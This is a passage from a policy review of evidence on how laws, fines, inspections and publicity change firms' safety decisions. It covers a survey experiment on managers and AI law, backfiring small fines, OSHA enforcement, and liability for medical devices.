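Managers rated each issue separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Still, the ratings did not all rise together. In the Accountability Act arm, safety rose relative to the other four issues. But a manager who ranks accidents above bias may still rank the launch date above both.

The budget question required a choice, but the choice didn't involve safety. The researchers shuffled the order of its six items for each respondent, and the results held when they left out people who had given the whole budget to one item. It would be better to have managers choose between another month of testing and an earlier launch, and to check whether those who had read about a law chose the extra testing more often.

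Managers also answered within minutes of reading about the law, whereas a product decision can take weeks and involve people who never saw the message. Testing for an immediate effect is still a sensible first step, because a message with no effect after five minutes is unlikely to have one after a month.

### Did managers say what the researchers wanted to hear?

Managers who read about AI law and then rate the importance of AI accidents may guess that the researchers expect them to show concern. Two features of the design make this less likely to explain the results. Each manager saw only one text, and so could not tell what varied between groups. The control group also read a list of ethical concerns that included safety, which gave it a similar hint.

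The answers also don't closely match the hints in the texts. The hints in the Accountability Act text were as much about bias and privacy as about safety, yet only the safety rating rose noticeably. Concern about privacy rose in the existing-law arm, although its text doesn't mention privacy. Automotive managers who wanted to please the researchers after reading about NHTSA would more likely have shown enthusiasm for innovation than concern about accidents.

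Any paragraph about law may make managers want to look responsible, since few would like to seem indifferent to accidents. This vaguer pressure is harder to rule out. Researchers can estimate how much it matters by telling one group outright which answer they expect. If even that barely changes the ratings, such demand effects are probably small. Researchers can also offer respondents something that takes a little effort to accept, such as a guide to testing AI systems, and count how many take it.

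### Doubts about the sample

Everyone in the final sample reported working at a firm with at least 50 employees, but 22.4 percent, or about 280 people, also reported that the firm's annual revenue was below $1 million. That is less than $20,000 per employee, which leaves very little after paying even the minimum wage. Some may have worked for charities, start-ups relying on investors' money, or employers with mostly part-time staff. Others may have given the revenue of only the shop or clinic where they worked, answered carelessly, or misdescribed their job to qualify for the survey.

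The working paper also has errors. Its table of respondents' characteristics groups managers by the largest budget they had ever handled, and the shares add up to 136 percent. The researchers controlled for past budgets, but this probably did little harm to the main results. For instance, the estimated effect of the Accountability Act on adoption is almost the same without any control variables.

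Random assignment is the best reason to trust the comparison despite doubts about individual respondents. People who reported revenue below $1 million made up 20 percent of the control group and between 20 and 26 percent of the other groups, so they cannot easily account for the differences. People who answer at random tend to make the measured effect smaller, because their ratings do not depend on what they read. If a quarter of the sample had answered at random, the average effect of 0.245 would imply an effect of roughly 0.33 among the rest.

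The four effects on safety average 0.21 at firms with revenue of $10 million or more, a group that includes none of the doubtful cases, and 0.28 at smaller firms. The larger-firm average is less certain, with a standard error of about 0.11, but the effect does not seem to come only from people with implausible answers. None of this makes the sample representative of managers who decide when an AI product is safe enough to release.

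### Later experiments with managers

The 2019 experiment seems to have no direct replication. The later study closest in subject, *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, gave some managers of Danish firms information about AI's economic consequences and about regulation. The information partly increased the concern they expressed about AI, but did not significantly change which policies they favored, such as regulation, retraining or compensation. The study did not measure how the firms planned to prevent accidents.

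Merritt and colleagues, including Lee from the 2019 study, tested news about AI that was unrelated to law. In November 2025 they showed managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos: productivity gains from AI, AI replacing workers, or a placebo with general facts about AI companies. The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and their staffing plans by 0.2. The productivity video had no significant average effect, perhaps because most managers were already optimistic.

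In the same units, the 2019 legal texts reduced planned adoption by 0.14 to 0.22. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured adoption differently, but any unwelcome news may lead managers to plan less adoption. If so, the 2019 drop is weak evidence that managers were responding to law as such.

Merritt and colleagues also improved on the 2019 design in ways a repeat study could copy. They registered their main outcomes and analysis before the main survey, checked twice that respondents supervised someone, and asked a question after each video to test whether people had followed it. After trying out the survey on about 300 managers, they replaced the original placebo, a history of AI, because they worried that it might itself change beliefs about productivity. The 2019 control text, which mentioned safety, would have benefited from the same scrutiny. They also asked about beliefs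 that might explain the results. The job-loss video's effect on adoption and advocacy seemed to come about equally from lower expected benefits and higher perceived risks.

*Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance* (Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer, 2025) is a German team's registered plan for an experiment with managers. The managers first estimate how many workers in their industry hold a given view of AI. In a second survey a few weeks later, half of them learn the true figure before they answer questions about their plans. The researchers will also record whether managers ask for links to information and support on using AI. Later they intend to match the answers to each firm's actual use of AI.

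The gap between the surveys makes it possible to separate what managers already believed from what the information changed. It does not test whether the effect lasts, because managers received the information only in the second survey. To test that, a repeat of the 2019 experiment would need to survey managers again some weeks after they read about the law, and preferably collect records of what their firms then spent on testing.

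A repeat of the experiment would also have to vary one feature of the legal text at a time. For example, managers might read paragraphs of equal length about the same law, with an enforcer named in only some of them. The resulting differences in their answers are likely to be small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1 between two texts, researchers would need roughly 1,800 managers for each text, about seven times as many as in 2019. Ehrgott and colleagues plan for up to 2,000 firms per group.

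## Experiments in which weak penalties reduced compliance

Some experiments have found that small fines reduce compliance. On the deterrence account, even a small fine should increase compliance a little, because it makes breaking the rule slightly more expensive. The 2019 survey did not test fines of different sizes.

### Managers of polluting firms

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to play managers in a polluting industry. The firms had agreed to run costly equipment that cleans the gas from their smokestacks. Each manager could save money by running it less than agreed, but if every firm did so, the air would stay dirty. Psychologists call this a social dilemma, and cooperating meant keeping to the agreement.

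In the first of three studies, participants who faced a weak penalty for breaking the agreement, with a small fine and a low chance of being caught, cooperated less than those who faced no penalty. Deterrence cannot explain this result, since even a small expected fine gives people more reason to comply than no fine.

The second study had the same outcome and also recorded what kind of decision participants thought they were making. Those who faced a penalty were more likely to see it as a business decision, and less likely to see it as an ethical one, than those who faced none. These were self-reports, however, so some participants may have called it a business decision to justify a choice they were already inclined to make.

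Tenbrunsel and Messick concluded from the third study that the presence of a penalty influences whether people see a decision as a business or an ethical one, which then determines whether the penalty's strength matters. People who see a business decision weigh the fine and the chance of being caught, while those who see an ethical decision pay little attention to either because they are trying to answer a different question. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, phrase that question as "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?"

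A strong penalty can therefore restore compliance even if the manager still sees the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Breaking the agreement now costs her more than keeping it. She will probably comply while that is true, and reconsider if inspections become rarer or the equipment becomes more expensive to run.

### A safety cost and an expected fine

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a manager's company $300,000 in lost sales. She sees the testing as a duty to the product's users and would give up as much as $400,000 to fulfill it, so she tests even without a law.

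A new law then sets a fine of $500,000 for releasing a product without adequate testing. She puts the chance of having to pay at 10 percent, so the expected fine is $50,000. Her decision depends on how she takes the rule:

- **As a duty:** the fine adds to what she already felt. Her reasons to test are worth $450,000, more than the $300,000 cost, and she tests.
- **As a price:** only the fine counts. Launching now saves $300,000 for an expected payment of $50,000, and she launches.

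Most people would probably fall somewhere between the two. Let M be the weight of the duty in dollars, k the share of it that disappears once there is a fine, p the chance of paying, F the fine and C the cost of testing. She tests if:

(1 − k)M + pF > C

The fine weakens her overall motive whenever kM is larger than pF. With these numbers, that happens if she loses more than an eighth of her sense of duty, since $50,000 is an eighth of $400,000. She would still test at that point, because her duty was originally worth more than the testing cost. She launches only if she loses more than three-eighths of that sense of duty.

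If she treats the rule purely as a price and the chance of paying the fine stays at 10 percent, the fine must exceed $3 million before she tests. A $4 million fine would be enough, because its expected cost is $400,000. But if the chance of paying fell to 5 percent, the expected cost would drop to $200,000 and she would launch without testing. If she had kept her original sense of duty, she would have tested in either case.

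### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a small fine could reduce compliance outside the laboratory too. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and their contracts did not specify what would happen if parents came late. When parents were late, a teacher stayed with the child.

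For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four were the control group. At the start of week 17 the six centers withdrew the fine without explanation.

The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking fine of 75 shekels. The table shows the average weekly number of late arrivals per center, calculated from the weekly counts in the article.

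| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four control centers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine period (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals at the fined centers more than doubled, from roughly one pickup in twenty to one in nine, and stayed at that level after the fine ended. They averaged 16.4 a week over the whole period of the fine.

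Chance is unlikely to explain the result, although the sample was only ten centers after the researchers dropped two with incomplete records. Late arrivals rose at all six fined centers, and each had a larger increase than any control center. There are 210 ways to choose six centers from ten, so if the fine had no effect, the probability that random assignment would put the six largest increases in the fined group was 1 in 210.

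### Two explanations for the late parents

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor and were reluctant to abuse it, but after the notice went up, they saw it as a service they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty. The service was also convenient, and its price of 10 shekels would have paid a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes. Economists say that an incentive crowds out a moral or social motive when it weakens a motive of that kind that had been restraining people.

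The other explanation depends on what parents learned from the fine, not on morals. Before the fine, parents did not know how the center would treat someone who was often late, and it might even have expelled the child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that they had nothing worse to fear.

Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game with two types of owner, one willing to expel a child and one who will go no further than a fine. Parents don't know which type the owner is, so they limit how late they come. An owner who imposes a fine reveals that she won't expel a child. Parents then come as late as suits them if the extra time is worth more to them than the fine. They keep doing so after she withdraws the fine, because they still know she won't expel a child.

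The second explanation accounts more easily for what happened after week 16. If the fine had turned a favor into a purchase, removing it might have reversed the change. To explain why it did not, the researchers had to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. They did not think their data could rule out either explanation.

They also described their own experiment, which gives the first explanation some support. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those who heard nothing about extra money. The tiny payment may have changed how people saw the task, although the experiment involved rewards rather than fines.

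The two explanations have different implications for regulators. If a small fine makes managers forget a duty, describing the rule in terms of the people it protects may help. If managers infer from a small fine that the regulator has no stronger measures, rewording the rule will do little, and the regulator would have to show that it can also impose a harsher penalty, such as taking the product off the market.

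*Is a Fine Still a Price?* reports an attempt to replicate the day-care study by giving vignettes to people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor platform. Researchers can use this method to test different versions of the same situation at little expense. But the respondents have no child waiting for them and no teacher to face, so their answers are a weak check on what the parents in Haifa did.

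### Managers judging corporate offenses

Criminologists have used vignettes to ask businesspeople whether they would break the law. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson examined intentions to commit four types of corporate crime. The possible gains and losses from an offense made almost no difference to people with strong moral objections to it, but threats of legal punishment and informal consequences deterred people with weaker objections.

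That pattern resembles Tenbrunsel and Messick's finding that the strength of a penalty matters mainly to people who see the choice as a business decision. But Paternoster and Simpson compared people whose moral views already differed, and did not test whether a threat of punishment weakens those views.

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* reported that deterrence worked no better on chief executives with a weaker belief in the law, or on those who said they thought about sanctions more. Belief in the law differs from a moral objection to a particular offense, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But the second result is hard to reconcile with the attention account, because making penalties more salient should make them more effective.

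Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, collected answers to 237 scenarios from 161 people. Seventy worked for two large manufacturers, one in steel and one in pulp and paper. The other 91 came from a commercial mailing list of people who made environmental decisions at a wide range of organizations. Only three of the 48 manufacturers contacted agreed to take part, and one of them later withdrew. Only about 12 percent of the people who received a letter logged in to the survey.

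In one scenario, a manager ignored an order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the other, a manager released a toxic substance into a local waterway at levels far above the permitted limit. Respondents rated the chance that they would do the same on a scale from 0 to 10. They answered zero in 57.5 percent of the scenarios about the order and in 82.3 percent of those about the toxic release. The researchers counted any higher rating as willingness to offend.

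Respondents who expected legal punishment to be more likely and more serious were less willing to offend. Each one-unit increase on the researchers' scale of legal threat was associated with 43 percent lower odds of being willing (the probability of being willing divided by the probability of not being willing). For informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates, the odds were 51 percent lower. If 30 percent of managers were willing at first, these reductions would lower the share to about 20 percent for legal threat and 17 percent for informal consequences.

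The researchers asked respondents how likely and serious punishment would be but did not assign them different levels of it, so these figures do not show that a legal threat caused anyone to refrain. Someone who would never dump toxic waste may also imagine harsher consequences for those who do. When the researchers analyzed the two groups of respondents separately, legal threats predicted the answers of the manufacturers' employees, while informal threats predicted those of people from the mailing list.

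The researchers did randomly vary other details of the scenarios, including whether the firm had ethics training or a hotline, whether ethics guided its hiring and promotions, and whether it had fired or reprimanded earlier offenders. None of these had a detectable effect in the main analysis, although the sample was too small to detect modest effects. Respondents who thought the offense would advance their career were more willing to commit it, even when the analysis accounted for both kinds of threat.

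Simpson and colleagues also suggested that officials could emphasize harm to people and wildlife when announcing environmental rules. In their results section, respondents were less willing to offend if they thought the act was dangerous, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included legal or informal threats. They nonetheless write in their conclusion that the effect held in every model. Respondents tended to expect heavier consequences for more dangerous acts, so the study could not clearly separate concern for victims from fear of punishment.

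The study also could not detect the backfire that Tenbrunsel and Messick found, because its statistical model assumed that each step up the scale of legal threat changed the odds by the same proportion. If willingness to offend rose when a weak threat replaced no threat and then fell as the threat grew, the model would have averaged the rise and the fall.

### How far the results apply to firms

Participants in a role-play do not risk their jobs or their company's money. In a real firm, several people may share a decision about safety, and a lawyer may have worked out the expected fine before any of them considers the ethics. If everyone already sees the choice as a business decision, a weak penalty has no ethical view to displace and may slightly improve compliance. It is more likely to reduce compliance where engineers and managers have treated safety as a duty and a regulator then introduces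 a small fine.

Many managers may not start by weighing the risk of punishment. In the interviews reported in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, managers generally did not think in terms of deterrence when they described ethical choices at work. When they did, they had in mind offenses such as embezzlement and bribery, not offenses committed on the company's behalf.

The parents in Haifa differ from managers in other ways that limit the comparison. They knew the teacher they kept late, they paid the fine themselves, and they could be sure the center would notice a late pickup. A manager may never meet the people her product could injure, her company would usually pay any fine, and quite possibly no regulator would find out about a violation. She may therefore have a weaker personal motive for a fine to crowd out, but also less reason to fear the fine.

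Penalties can also strengthen moral motives. In experiments on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate, and disapproved more of others who failed to, when there were formal sanctions. In a vignette survey of American managers, the threat of legal action had no direct effect on the likelihood of misconduct but appeared to work partly by changing how managers judged the ethics of the act. This fits the account in which managers take a law as a signal of their duty.

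A penalty can also affect what managers think of their competitors. The review chapter *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* argues that sanctions undermine trust in other people's motives. A manager who believes rival firms test their products only to avoid a fine may expect them to stop when enforcement weakens, and may then be less willing to be the only one paying for tests.

Evidence from real firms is mixed on whether penalties reduce violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that a fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, which the researchers attributed to the regulator's tougher reputation. The parents in Haifa may instead have concluded from their fine that the center was lenient. However, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007), in *Why Do Corporations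 Obey Environmental Law?*, found little evidence in company-level data that either punitive or cooperative measures deterred violations.

Neither result settles whether a weak penalty is worse than none. Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of one more fine under a law that firms already knew, whereas Tenbrunsel and Messick compared a weak penalty with no penalty. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed a systematic review of research on corporate deterrence but noted that most of the tests in it had limitations. A direct test would randomly assign firms to no penalty, a weak one or a strong one and record their safety spending.

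## Workplace safety inspections and publicity in the United States

Inspectors of American workplaces record the violations they find, and employers and insurers record injuries and their costs. Researchers can use these records, which include information that surveys and role-plays leave out, to test whether legal pressure changes what firms do and how many accidents they have.

### How OSHA inspects and fines

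The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces safety standards in 29 states, while the other 21 run their own programs. Its inspectors normally arrive without notice, though an employer can require them to get a warrant. According to an OSHA fact sheet, they go first to places where someone is in imminent danger, then to those that have reported a death or severe injury, and then to those that workers have complained about. Targeted inspections of hazardous industries and workplaces have lower priority.

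The inspector walks through the site with representatives of the employer and the workers, talks to employees in private and checks the injury records. If she finds a violation, OSHA has six months from the date it occurred to issue a citation. The citation sets a deadline for removing the hazard and may propose a fine. The employer can settle with the agency or, within 15 working days, contest the citation before an independent commission.

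The maximum fine in 2026 is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, according to OSHA (2026). The fine for a serious violation starts between $7,093 and the maximum, depending on how bad an injury could be and how likely it is. OSHA then reduces the fine for small employers. Since July 2025, the reduction has been as much as 70 percent for firms with up to 25 workers, which lowers their top fine for a serious violation to $4,965.

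OSHA carried out 34,625 inspections in fiscal year 2024. It is responsible for about 7 million worksites, so it visits at most one in 200 each year. If every site were equally likely to be inspected, a hazard that would bring the top fine for a serious violation would have an expected cost of about $83 a year for a large employer and $25 for a small one. Dangerous sites are more likely to be inspected, and an inspector may find several violations in one visit. Even so, these are weak penalties, of the kind that backfired in some experiments, and an employer who considered only the expected fine would leave many hazards unfixed.

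### Random inspections in California

Simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are misleading. Inspectors often come after an accident, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone inspects it. This makes inspections look more effective than they are. But inspected workplaces also tend to be more dangerous to begin with, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Statistical adjustments may not solve this problem, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate.

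Random selection avoids this problem, and California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection that way. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for random inspection but not chosen.

Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries than the control group. Their workers' compensation costs, which cover medical care and lost wages after an injury, were 26 percent lower. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19 percent less (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81).

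In California, the total cost of recorded injuries fell by more than their number, which is some evidence against the possibility that inspected firms merely discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Underreporting should have the opposite effect, because a firm can hide a sprained wrist more easily than an amputation. However, the 26 percent fall in cost is probably the less certain of the two figures, because a few very expensive injuries can make up much of the total.

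The researchers also looked for harm to the firms' business and found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, and no effect on their survival. With 409 firms in each group, the study could have missed a small loss, but it would probably have detected a large one.

This is good news for employers, but it makes it harder to tell whether their priorities changed, because these firms seem to have given up little for safety. The inspectors may have persuaded managers to care more about accidents, or they may have pointed out unnoticed hazards that were cheap to fix. An inspection combines expert advice, a deadline, a possible fine and several hours of management's attention, and the comparison measures only their combined effect.

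### Press releases about violators

OSHA also publicizes some of the violations it finds. In April 2009 it proposed $73,275 in fines against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and issued a press release describing missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. At that time each of OSHA's ten regional offices had its own practice for issuing press releases. The following month headquarters introduced common thresholds. Seven regions would issue a release when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, and the other three would do so at $45,000.

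Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used these thresholds to estimate the effect of publicity. A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to issue a press release about the first. Employers could not easily aim to stay just below the threshold, because OSHA had told only its own staff about it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, treats cases close to a cutoff almost as if chance had put them on one side or the other.

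To see whether the publicity affected other workplaces, Johnson looked at later inspections of those in the same sector and area as the one OSHA had fined. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that a press release reduced violations by 73 percent within five kilometers. *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), in Insurance Journal, gives reductions of about 36 percent within 10 kilometers and about 30 percent within 50. Workplaces near a publicized violator also had fewer injuries.

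The figure of 73 percent is less certain than it sounds. In the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces within five kilometers of one fined above the threshold had 0.43 fewer violations on average, compared with a mean of 2.29 in the control group. That is a reduction of 19 percent, and at 1.7 standard errors it just misses the usual test of significance. But crossing the threshold only made a press release more likely. To estimate the effect of the release itself, a researcher divides the difference in violations by the increase in the chance of a release:

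effect of a release = difference in violations ÷ increase in the chance of a release

A 73 percent reduction from a mean of 2.29 is about 1.67 violations. This agrees with the raw difference of 0.43 violations if crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by about 26 percentage points (0.43 ÷ 1.67). Dividing the raw difference by 0.26 makes both the estimate and any random error about four times as large.

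The appendix also breaks the difference down by time since the fine. At workplaces near those fined above the threshold, violations were lower by 0.42 in the first six months, 0.70 in the next six, 0.37 in the second year and 0.50 in the third. Each estimate is imprecise, but there is no sign that the effect faded, as it might have if it came only from a brief reminder to managers.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. This relies on earlier research in which an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. A 30 percent reduction is about five-eighths as large, so a release would equal 210 inspections if it had this effect on somewhat more than 300 workplaces within 50 kilometers. The result depends heavily on how many workplaces the news reaches. In the working-paper version,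 Johnson (2017) estimated at least 40 inspections.

### Why publicity might work

Johnson's working paper suggested several explanations, one of which is that bad publicity is expensive. Workers who learn about hazards from the newspaper may quit, demand higher pay or press for safer conditions, and customers may go elsewhere. Managers at other firms then have a reason to fix hazards before OSHA finds them, to protect their firms' reputations. On this explanation, the fine matters mainly because it triggers the press release.

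Another explanation is that publicity changes OSHA's reputation. Most workplaces go many years without an inspection, so some managers may hardly know that the agency is active. A story about a large fine nearby can raise their estimate of their own chance of being inspected and show them which hazards OSHA is currently looking for.

The story may also draw managers' attention to safety. A manager who reads about missing guardrails may check her own, even if she doesn't expect an inspector or reporter to visit.

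The best evidence for the first explanation comes from differences in union strength. Johnson compared areas by the share of workers in unions and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. After a press release about another firm, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions, whether or not they were unionized themselves, but did not improve in areas with weak unions. A reminder should work about equally well in both, so the result suggests that managers were responding to what their workers might do.

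Areas with strong unions may differ from others in other ways, though, because union strength was not randomly assigned. In a talk with the same title, Johnson (2022) reported that press releases also had larger effects where local newspapers were strong. If places with strong unions also tend to have strong newspapers, the two influences are difficult to separate.

The wording of the releases may also have mattered. OSHA presented violations as dangers to workers, and in its release about the poultry plant it suggested that the company had not made safety part of its culture. Virkkunen similarly focused on victims when describing the EU ban on AI-generated sexual images. But OSHA did not issue a more neutral version for comparison, so the effect of this framing is unknown.

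### What managers remember about other firms' penalties

Criminologists call it general deterrence when a penalty against one firm makes other firms more careful. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) asked managers whether they had heard about such penalties. They chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in 2000. In one, an asbestos contractor went to prison for 41 months for sending workers into a contaminated area without protective gear. The researchers telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same states and industries as these cases. About 80 percent of the facilities they contacted agreed to take part.

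Eighty-nine percent of the respondents could remember at least one fine against another company, but only 42 percent recognized the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. Of those willing to guess the fine in that case, 68 percent gave a figure about ten times too low.

Yet 63 percent said news of a penalty elsewhere in their industry had at some point led them to act. Most of these actions were modest: 57 percent of respondents had reviewed their environmental programs, 35 percent had changed their monitoring, and 32 percent had installed new equipment. The researchers estimated that only 10 to 20 percent had acted because of the particular case they were asked about.

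Deterrence does not appear to explain these actions, because the managers who acted were not the ones who thought detection and fines most likely. The number of specific examples a manager could describe, from none to two, did predict action. Each additional example multiplied the odds of having acted by about 2.7. For instance, if half of the managers with no example had acted, 73 percent of those with one would have.

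Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of penalties mainly reminds and reassures managers. Most firms already intend to obey the law, and many violations happen because an employee neglects a routine or misunderstands a complicated rule. A manager who hears that another plant has paid a large fine checks that her own plant is still following its procedures. She also learns that competitors who break the rules get caught, so the money her company spends on compliance does not put it at a disadvantage.

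The second point is that sanctions may reassure firms about their rivals rather than undermine trust in them. The researchers did not measure reassurance directly, but 85 percent of respondents considered the punishment in the case reasonable once they knew what it was, and most of those who objected thought it too lenient. Many also described violators in moral terms, as people who "didn't care" or had tried to cover something up.

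The survey is poor evidence of cause. Managers reported their own actions, and they were asked about anything they had ever done but only about present risk. A manager who once overhauled her plant's monitoring after a rival's fine may remember the fine because of the overhaul. Managers were also asked how likely the authorities were to catch a hypothetical plant that broke the law, rather than their own plant. A manager might think violators usually get caught and still feel no threat, because she does not consider herself one.

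*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), a companion study, drew on longer interviews with managers in the chemical and electroplating industries. Years of steady inspection and enforcement seemed to matter much more to these managers than any single penalty. An Oregon survey had similar results. According to Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38 percent of companies had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about its inspections, compared with 14 percent after hearing about penalties against other firms.

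### Letters to employers

Letters from the regulator are the closest equivalent in these programs to the paragraphs managers read in the 2019 survey. For years OSHA wrote to employers with high injury rates, telling them they might be inspected (Abt Global 2024) and urging those with fewer than 250 employees to use a free consultation service that imposes no fines. After the April 2011 mailing, employers of that size who received a letter were 21 percent more likely to request a consultation than those who did not.

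*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the letters also reduced injuries. The trial covered 2,520 worksites with high injury rates. In 2011 OSHA was to send only a letter to 840 of them, a letter and an inspector to another 840, and neither to the other 840, which served as control groups. The researchers then used follow-up inspections to record injuries and violations.

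The injury rate in the table is the yearly number of cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, per 100 full-time workers. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Result | Letter only | Letter and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate in the control group | 6.52 | 6.39 |
| Estimated change in the injury rate | −0.05 (−1.16 to 1.05) | −0.47 (−1.58 to 0.63) |
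| Estimated change in the chance of a later violation, in percentage points | +1.5 (−4.2 to 7.2) | +0.5 (−7.4 to 8.4) |

None of the four changes is statistically significant. The estimated effect of the letter alone is almost exactly zero, but the letter could have cut injuries by as much as 18 percent or increased them by as much as 16 percent. Earlier research had put the effect of such letters at less than 2 percent, and this trial was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

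A letter followed by an inspection was associated with about 7 percent fewer injuries, close to the 9 percent in California. But the confidence interval runs from a 25 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase, so the trial neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result. Only 73 percent of the sites due for an inspection received one, as did 7 percent of the corresponding control group. If the letter alone had no effect and the estimate is otherwise right, an actual inspection would reduce injuries by about 11 percent.

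Several other problems weakened the trial. The researchers had planned to take injury rates from an annual survey, but OSHA cancelled it. They instead used records from the follow-up inspections, which gave injury rates for only 703 of the 1,255 sites in the letter comparison and 572 of the 1,265 in the other. They also had no record of which employers had received a letter. The most serious problem was that OSHA's website listed control sites among the recipients, so safety consultants, equipment vendors or unions may have contacted those employers too.

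Researchers working with OSHA later tried to improve the letters employers receive after an inspection. About 20 percent of employers with citations were not resolving them by fixing the hazards and paying the fines, according to Mathematica, a research organization. From summer 2015 to spring 2016, the researchers tested a handout at the end of the inspection, a simpler cover letter, a reminder postcard and a telephone call. The Department of Labor reported that in one phase these changes raised the employer response rate by 3.9 percentage points. The share of employers referred to debt collection fell by 4.4 points.

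Letters thus seem to work best when the employer's next step is easy, such as requesting a free consultation or answering a citation. The citation trial did not measure injuries, and an employer can pay a fine promptly without becoming more careful.

### Conditions that AI often lacks

Studies of inspections depend on injuries being common enough to count. At a site with 200 workers and the same injury rate as the federal control groups, a 9 percent reduction would mean about one fewer case a year. Researchers have a reasonable chance of detecting that across hundreds of sites. They cannot measure a reduction in the disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent, since none has happened yet. Automated driving is an exception within AI, because crashes are visible and companies have to report many of them.

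Smaller AI failures are more frequent, but they can be hard to recognize. A worker who loses a finger knows which machine caused the injury, whereas a job applicant may never find out that a biased algorithm rejected them.

Johnson's study depended on repeated inspections of many similar workplaces under the same detailed standards. An inspector can see whether a platform has a guardrail, but judging whether a company has tested a general-purpose model enough is much harder, and California's law leaves developers to set out their own approach. With only a few frontier developers, a researcher also could not compare thousands of inspections near firms just above and below a threshold. Publicity might still influence those developers, but a study like Johnson's could not measure the effect.

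The reminders that Thornton and colleagues describe also depend on how long the law has been enforced. They surveyed managers more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began, and cautioned that penalties against other firms may matter more when regulation is new. Most AI laws are new, so managers have few penalties to remember, and their firms may not yet have settled routines to check. A first large fine could therefore affect AI companies more than another pollution fine affected the surveyed managers, though probably by showing them that the law will be enforced rather than by reminding them of something they already do.

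Factory hazards endanger workers, who can quit, complain to OSHA or organize. This is probably why publicity had more effect where unions were strong. AI systems more often harm customers or strangers, who can't put pressure on the company in these ways and may have to sue it instead.

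## Product liability and safety invention in medical devices

Fear of lawsuits over injuries may lead a firm to invent safer products. It may also lead the firm to stop selling risky products or to avoid learning how risky they are. Medical devices are useful for studying these responses because patents and FDA applications record what manufacturers invented and when.

### Negligence and strict liability

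A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-rays from many angles into detailed images of the inside of the body. Suppose a technician chooses the wrong settings and the machine gives no warning, so a patient receives far too much radiation and sues the manufacturer.

Under negligence, an injured patient must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. One way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an alarm costs $2,000 per scanner and cuts the chance of a serious overdose over the machine's life from 2 percent to 1 percent. If an overdose does $500,000 of harm, the alarm prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless. A manufacturer that fits the alarm owes nothing for the overdoses that still happen.

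Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. In the purest form of the rule, the manufacturer pays for every overdose the scanner causes, including those the alarm fails to prevent, which add another $5,000 to the expected cost of each machine.

Both rules make the alarm worth fitting, but they reward further invention differently. Suppose engineers could invent a feature that prevents the remaining overdoses and costs $3,000 per scanner. Under pure strict liability, those overdoses cost the manufacturer $5,000 per scanner, so the feature would save it $2,000 on each machine. Under negligence, the feature would save it nothing unless courts came to regard the feature as part of reasonable care. But until the feature exists, the added $5,000 per scanner under strict liability may lead the manufacturer to drop the product.

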